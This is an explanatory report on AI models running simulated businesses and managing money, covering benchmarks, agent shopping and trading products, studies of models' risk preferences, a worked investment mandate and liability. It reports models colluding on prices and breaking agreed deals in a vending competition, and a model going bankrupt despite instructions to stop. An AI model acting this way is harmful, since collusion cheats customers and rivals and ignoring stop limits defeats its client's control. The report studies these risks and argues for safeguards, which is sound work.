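The researchers conclude that scale, price and token use don't predict the ranking. Opus 4.8 finished slightly below Sonnet 5, which is from a smaller and cheaper class, but gaps this small could be chance, since several models' scores varied by more than 20 points between runs. The correlation between token use and score was −0.19, but with 15 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.4. The ranking fits general capability quite well at the extremes. Fable 5 came first on both tracks, and Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, came last or next to last.

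The solo and shared-league rankings of all 15 models have a rank correlation of about 0.58. They agree more closely than rankings in the trading contests have, although the shared league took place only once and the models in it reacted to one another.

Even here, the rankings depended on how long the simulation ran. In one solo world, the correlation between the interim and final rankings was only 0.19 after five years, but 0.78 after 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished twelfth. Luck explains only part of this, because investments in young players and facilities take years to pay off, and an early leader may have spent less on them.

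Models with higher scores tended to keep less cash idle, renew contracts earlier and cut slow investments as the end approached. Holding cash can reflect either risk aversion or a failure to carry out a plan. In the shared league, Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its spare cash on better players, but it finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. Some KellyBench agents similarly wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it.

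Six people who had never played the game also tried it. Four were permanently fired before the end, and the best scored 74.6, about the same as the lower-ranked models. So these models were better managers than most beginners, though this is little evidence of how they would compare with experienced players.

### Vending machines and start-ups

Newer models have tended to earn more in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs. The model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. The score is the average final bank balance across five runs. In late 2025, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro overtook Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been well ahead of other models. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, even the top models make only a small fraction of the roughly $63,000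 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could make in the year.

The trend has exceptions. Claude Fable 5 came first on both FM-Bench tracks, but the news tracker Distill Intelligence reports in *Andon Labs* that the model underperformed on Vending-Bench.

Capability seems to matter more in Vending-Bench 2 than in FM-Bench, partly because the Vending-Bench 2 comparison spans several generations of models. Most of the FM-Bench models were leading systems from about the same period, and a link between capability and results is harder to see among models of similar ability. Models also do better in the vending simulation if they stay organised through a very long record of orders and messages, which newer models are better at. All 15 models completed 20 years of FM-Bench, so their scores depended more on how well they valued players and timed investments. The scoring adds to the contrast,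 because a bank balance doubles when earnings double, while doubling a large tally of honours in FM-Bench adds only about 12 points.

The main obstacle to making money in a financial market is that prices already reflect what other well-informed traders know. Neither simulation has this obstacle, so a vending business can earn more simply by restocking on time.

Simulated start-ups have been harder for models. Only three models finished CEO-Bench's 500 simulated days with more money than they started with, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*. A simple fixed-rule program did better than nearly all the models. In FM-Bench, by contrast, a similar program scored only 17, well below every model. He, Jain and colleagues' *YC-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models in a one-year start-up simulation and found that how much a model used its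 notes best predicted its success.

Higher earnings can also come from conduct that would be illegal in a real business. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

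## What follows for letting a model manage money on its own?

The evidence supports letting a model research and carry out trades, but not letting it decide how much of someone's money to risk. Models are poor at guessing how much risk a person wants to take, and some raise their stakes after losing. A client should therefore set the limits and have a bank, a broker or a separate program enforce them. Companies that offer spending and trading agents already provide some such limits, but customers can switch several of them off.

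### What agents may do today

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that work in the background through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, on December 2 (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Plus subscribers in the US can now also use ChatGPT Wallet, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

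ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents called Dots make purchases. The user adds a card once, and the Dot helps to find the item. The user then reviews the item, the total and the card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI promises this check for every purchase and says that the agent never sees the card details (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). But in a statement quoted by Steele (*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026), the company said that users would eventually approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods.

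Trading agents already have more freedom. In May 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents. In September, Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and announced a version built into its app. Agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, a figure that includes actions such as looking up prices as well as trades. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the brokerages eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents.

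| Product | Does the customer approve each action? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | yes, every purchase | agent cannot see card details |
| Robinhood credit card for agents | optional | monthly spending limit |
| Robinhood account with the customer's own agent | not if the customer has told the agent to act without asking | agent can trade only in a separate account |
| Robinhood's built-in agents | on by default, can be switched off | separate account, optional cap on trade size |

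Human approval is a better safeguard for shopping than for trading. A shopper can see whether the Dot has picked the right shoes at the right price, whereas someone approving a trade has to judge whether it is likely to pay off. People are not good at checking a model on such questions. In the experiment by Sun, Li and colleagues, seeing a model's answer raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

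Requiring approval for each trade also doesn't work while the customer is asleep. Robinhood plans to offer standing instructions called Loops, which can run a trading strategy overnight. Any protection then has to come from limits set beforehand.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Someone who manages another person's money should take the risks that person wants to take. Rethink Priorities applies this standard to proxies, but not to tools whose buyers know the tool's attitude to risk.

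OpenAI presents Dots as proxies, calling them "an extension of you" in *Introducing dots*. Robinhood's agents are closer to tools, since the customer picks a model and gives it a strategy. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the choices were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

A customer who chooses between these models may also be choosing an attitude to risk without knowing it. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token game, Claude Opus 5 was much more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol when acting on a person's behalf. The models on Robinhood's menu are different versions and may differ less from each other. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that agents can make errors and lose the whole investment, but it does not describe any model's attitude to risk. Price may influence the choice more than risk does, because Luna is free until the end of the year.

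Robinhood gives agents some of the information a good proxy needs. An agent can trade only in its own account but can read the balances, positions and past transactions in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. It can therefore calculate whether a $5,000 loss would be a tenth or a thousandth of what the customer holds there. It can't see a mortgage, a pension held elsewhere or a child about to start university unless the customer mentions them.

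A model that manages money for a client should not copy everything the client does. Someone whose choices change when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss would probably not want the model to reproduce that inconsistency. The model should follow the attitude to risk that the client would endorse after thinking about it, which is harder to observe than past choices.

### Guessing what people would choose

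Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested whether models can predict people's choices between gambles. The 9,831 problems came from a large experiment, and at least 15 people had answered each one. Five models predicted which gamble a person would pick, either answering immediately or writing out their reasoning first. The researchers compared these predictions with people's real choices and with the choices of someone who always picks the gamble with the higher expected value.

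The table shows the correlations. The researchers tested Claude 3 Opus only with written reasoning, to save money.

| Model | With real choices, no reasoning | With real choices, after reasoning | With highest EV, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
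| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices followed expected value far more closely than the real choices did, which had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value. The most capable models predicted people's choices better than Llama 3 8B did, but the larger difference was in how closely their predictions followed expected value.

Reasoning also made the models expect too much agreement among people. When they reasoned first, they nearly always gave the same prediction for a problem, as if everyone would choose alike. If 60% of people take one gamble and a model predicts that all of them will, its squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. GPT-4-Turbo's average error was about that with reasoning, and 0.14 without it. In a side experiment, GPT-4o predicted the choices of monkeys instead, and these predictions were closer to people's actual choices.

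A model managing money might try to learn a client's preferences from past transactions, but models assume that people choose rationally when they infer preferences from choices. Liu and colleagues gave models 47 cases in which someone had picked one set of objects over others, and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both largely fitted the assumption of rational choice. A model that interprets a client's records this way could mistake a panicked sale in a falling market for a considered preference for cash.

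These 2024 models were predicting the choices of strangers, so a current model that has information about its client could do better. It could also do worse if models whose own choices have moved closer to maximizing expected value predict that everyone else will choose that way too.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini play the part of individual survey respondents, based on each person's age, gender, education, income and city. The respondents were 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing, who had each made nine or ten choices between lotteries.

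In the Dhaka survey, the safer lottery paid 8 or 6 and the riskier one paid 20 or 1. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both, and rose from 10% in the first question to 100% in the last. More cautious people switch to the riskier lottery later. A risk-neutral person switches at the third question, where the riskier lottery's expected value is 6.7 and the safer one's is 6.6. Someone who values money by its logarithm switches at the seventh question.

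Both models made more cautious choices than the people they were imitating, though o1-mini's choices were closer to theirs. The models' answers were further from people's when the prompts were in Chinese, even for respondents in Nanjing and Hong Kong, who mostly use Chinese in daily life. The prompt's instruction to weigh expected income against potential risks may have contributed to the caution. The models were also instructed to give only their answers, which would put GPT-4o at a greater disadvantage because o1-mini reasons before it replies.

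The models also had only four personal details and a city to work from. Most of the Dhaka respondents were taxi drivers, all were men and none had a degree, so a model had little basis for telling them apart. A bank that asks new customers only for details like these would have the same problem.

The two studies suggest different errors. GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral when it predicted choices after reasoning in writing, and too cautious when it played a survey respondent without reasoning in writing first. A client therefore can't correct for them by always asking the model to be slightly bolder or more careful. It is safer to ask the client how much risk they want to take than to let the model guess.

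### Telling the model how much risk to take

Once the client has answered, the model has to follow the answer. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues study how far instructions can change a model's risk aversion. They argue that a model that responds more readily to such instructions can represent its user better. In their tests, DeepSeek's reasoning model and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite partly matched human attitudes, but notable differences remained.

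An adjective such as "cautious" is a poor instruction. Wang, Li and Chen found that the size of its effect is hard to control, and two clients who ask for caution may mean different things. A client who says "I can afford to lose $2,000" gives the model less to interpret, and a program can check whether the model stayed within that limit.

Responsiveness to the prompt also creates a risk. In tests by Tak and colleagues, a small model almost stopped gambling when the prompt described a frightened person. A trading agent reads news and web pages all day, and alarming text from a stranger could conceivably affect it in a similar way. If a limit is stated only in the prompt, anything else the agent reads could weaken its effect.

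### Limits that the model cannot change

Stakes and stopping rules should therefore sit in software that the agent cannot edit. The best evidence for this comes from the slot-machine experiments, in which Llama 3.1 8B often went bankrupt even when instructed to stop, but hardly ever when the game fixed the stake. Stronger models may follow such an instruction more reliably, but a fixed limit is easy to add and does not depend on the model's compliance.

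External limits also catch mistakes unrelated to risk attitudes. In KellyBench, Kimi K2.5 staked nearly all its money through a malformed command, which a cap of 10% per bet would have rejected.

Only some current safeguards are outside the model. Robinhood's separate account is one of them, because the broker refuses the agent's orders for any other account. The approval step for a customer's own agent seems to depend partly on the agent. At the May launch, Robinhood (2026) said agents would preview trades "when appropriate", and its overview says an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

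The model can still do the arithmetic, but it should take its probabilities from tested sources, such as market prices, published failure rates or its own checked record. Suppose a trade gains $100 if it works and loses $150 if it fails. If the model's estimate of a 70% chance of success is right, the trade gains $25 on average. But if trades the model rated at 70% have succeeded only 58% of the time, the trade loses $5 on average, and the client should decline it.

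A useful record takes time to build. With 100 past trades, the margin of error on that 58% is about 10 percentage points either way, which is small enough to show that the agent's estimate of 70% was too high. With 20 trades, the margin is about 22 points, and the estimate could still be right.

A trial with a small sum is worth running, but it mainly tests whether the agent follows instructions and formats its orders correctly. It may not predict how the agent will treat larger sums, since the leading models became more cautious as the amounts grew. A client who plans to hand over $200,000 could first give the agent a simulated account of that size. A few weeks of either trial won't show whether the agent picks investments well.

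### A worked mandate

Suppose a client has $50,000 in savings, wants an agent to invest $10,000 in shares, and does not want to lose more than $2,000. The mandate could read as follows.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Account | $10,000, separate from the rest; only the client can add money |
| Floor | $8,000 |
| Total stake | at most four times the balance above the floor, and never more than the balance |
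| Single stake | at most 10% of the balance in any one company |
| Not allowed | borrowing, short selling, options |
| Trades | at most 20 a month |
| Stop | if the balance falls to $8,200, sell everything and wait for the client |

The total stake follows a formula that investors call constant proportion portfolio insurance:

largest total stake = 4 × (balance − 8,000)

The balance starts $2,000 above the floor, so the agent can invest 4 × $2,000 = $8,000. If its shares fall by 10%, it loses $800, and the limit drops to 4 × $1,200 = $4,800. It must then sell shares until it is back under the limit. This table shows the account through three falls of 10%, assuming the agent always invests as much as the rule allows.

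| | Balance | Above the floor | Largest total stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| After one fall | $9,200 | $1,200 | $4,800 |
| After two | $8,720 | $720 | $2,880 |
| After three | $8,432 | $432 | $1,728 |

The account has lost $1,568. If the agent had held the original $8,000 of shares, it would have lost $2,168 and fallen below the floor. The rule cuts the stake after every loss, so an agent that tends to chase its losses has less money to do so each time.

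The rule can fail if prices drop too quickly for the agent to sell. With a multiple of 4, only a sudden fall of more than 25% would take the portfolio below the floor. US shares lost about 20% on October 19, 1987, so a broad portfolio would have stayed above the floor that day. A client who wants complete certainty can use a multiple of 1 and invest only $2,000.

Protection can also cost the client money. If shares fall by 10% and then recover completely, the account ends at $9,733, because it held fewer shares during the recovery. Simply holding the shares would have brought it back to $10,000. A client who could calmly sit through a large loss would be better off without the rule. The client should decide whether to use it, because the choice depends on their attitude to risk.

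The other terms cover losses that the formula misses. If one company collapses overnight, the client loses at most $1,000. Robinhood warns that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, in which case a separate account would not limit the loss. If the gap between buying and selling prices costs 0.1% of each $1,000 trade, 1,000 trades cost a tenth of the account. Three models in the Hong Kong contest made that many trades in six weeks.

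Robinhood already offers the separate account and a cap on trade size. A client who wants the changing limit may need a small program between the agent and the broker. A model could write this program, but the trading agent should not be able to alter it.

### When many agents choose alike

A rule that protects one client can cause trouble if everyone uses it. In the 1987 crash, many large investors were following similar rules and had to sell as prices fell. A presidential task force concluded that this selling had made the crash worse. Thousands of agents with the mandate above would also sell into a falling market.

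Agents might also choose alike because they share a model. Suppose N agents each misjudge the value of a share, and their errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with one another. The standard deviation of their average error is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Suppose each agent's error has a standard deviation of σ. With 150,000 agents, about the number of agent accounts at Robinhood in September, independent errors almost cancel out, and the average error is typically about σ/387. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the average error is typically about 0.32σ, over a hundred times larger, and adding more agents hardly reduces it. As more investors delegate, there are also fewer people who might trade against the agents and correct the price.

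There is some evidence that different models make similar choices. Reasoning models from different companies chose similarly in Ge and colleagues' gambles, and nearly all the newest models in the token game were close to risk-neutral. But a shared decision rule is less dangerous than a shared forecast, because two risk-neutral agents that disagree about a company's prospects will still trade with each other.

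Models have behaved less uniformly in markets. Returns varied even between runs of the same model in Wang's tests, and the models in the Hong Kong contest had very different trading habits. Real customers also give their agents different instructions. This variety should reduce the correlation, though many customers may ask for similar things.

Herding in the strict sense means following what others do, as opposed to reacting alike to the same news. Models' ability to calculate could make them herd less than people do, if they rely on their own estimates instead of others' choices. But the models Yechiam and Tarabeih tested readily copied reported human choices, sometimes to their detriment, so models are probably not immune. To measure herding, an experiment would have to show agents one another's trades and vary only what the others did. Alpha Arena's second round let some accounts see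 their rivals' standings, but it had only one account per model for each set of instructions, so its results can't distinguish imitation from luck.

Roberts also suggests that agents might confer and move into or out of an investment together. This is speculation about markets, although models in Andon Labs' vending simulation did coordinate prices, at least briefly.

### Who bears the loss?

Robinhood says in its terms that all investment decisions are the customer's, even when an agent places the order, and that it is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions. It also warns that agents may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. If a model takes more risk than the customer wanted and loses money, the customer has no claim on the broker under those terms.

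It is unclear whether this would always hold in law. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that an agent's suggestions are like those of a friend or the internet. The distinction matters because US investment advisers, unlike friends, have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest. But an agent that manages money on its own also places the trades, which a friend doesn't usually do.

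Lawmakers have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates brokers and advisers, whether agentic trading is safe and how it affects investor protections. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported the questions in July, after Robinhood launched its first tools for agents. These questions do not change who is liable, so for now customers should assume they will bear any losses.

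Shoppers have more protection than traders. OpenAI says Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, so someone whose Dot buys from a dishonest shop may be able to recover the money. No similar protection covers losses on a share that was bought correctly and then fell in price.

If an agent does something the customer never asked for, the outcome of a dispute will depend on the customer's instructions. Robinhood says its support team can compare what a customer asked an agent to do with what the agent did. That comparison is simple if the customer capped each company at 10% of the balance and the agent put 30% into one, but if the customer only asked the agent to be sensible, the team may have no specific instruction to check against.
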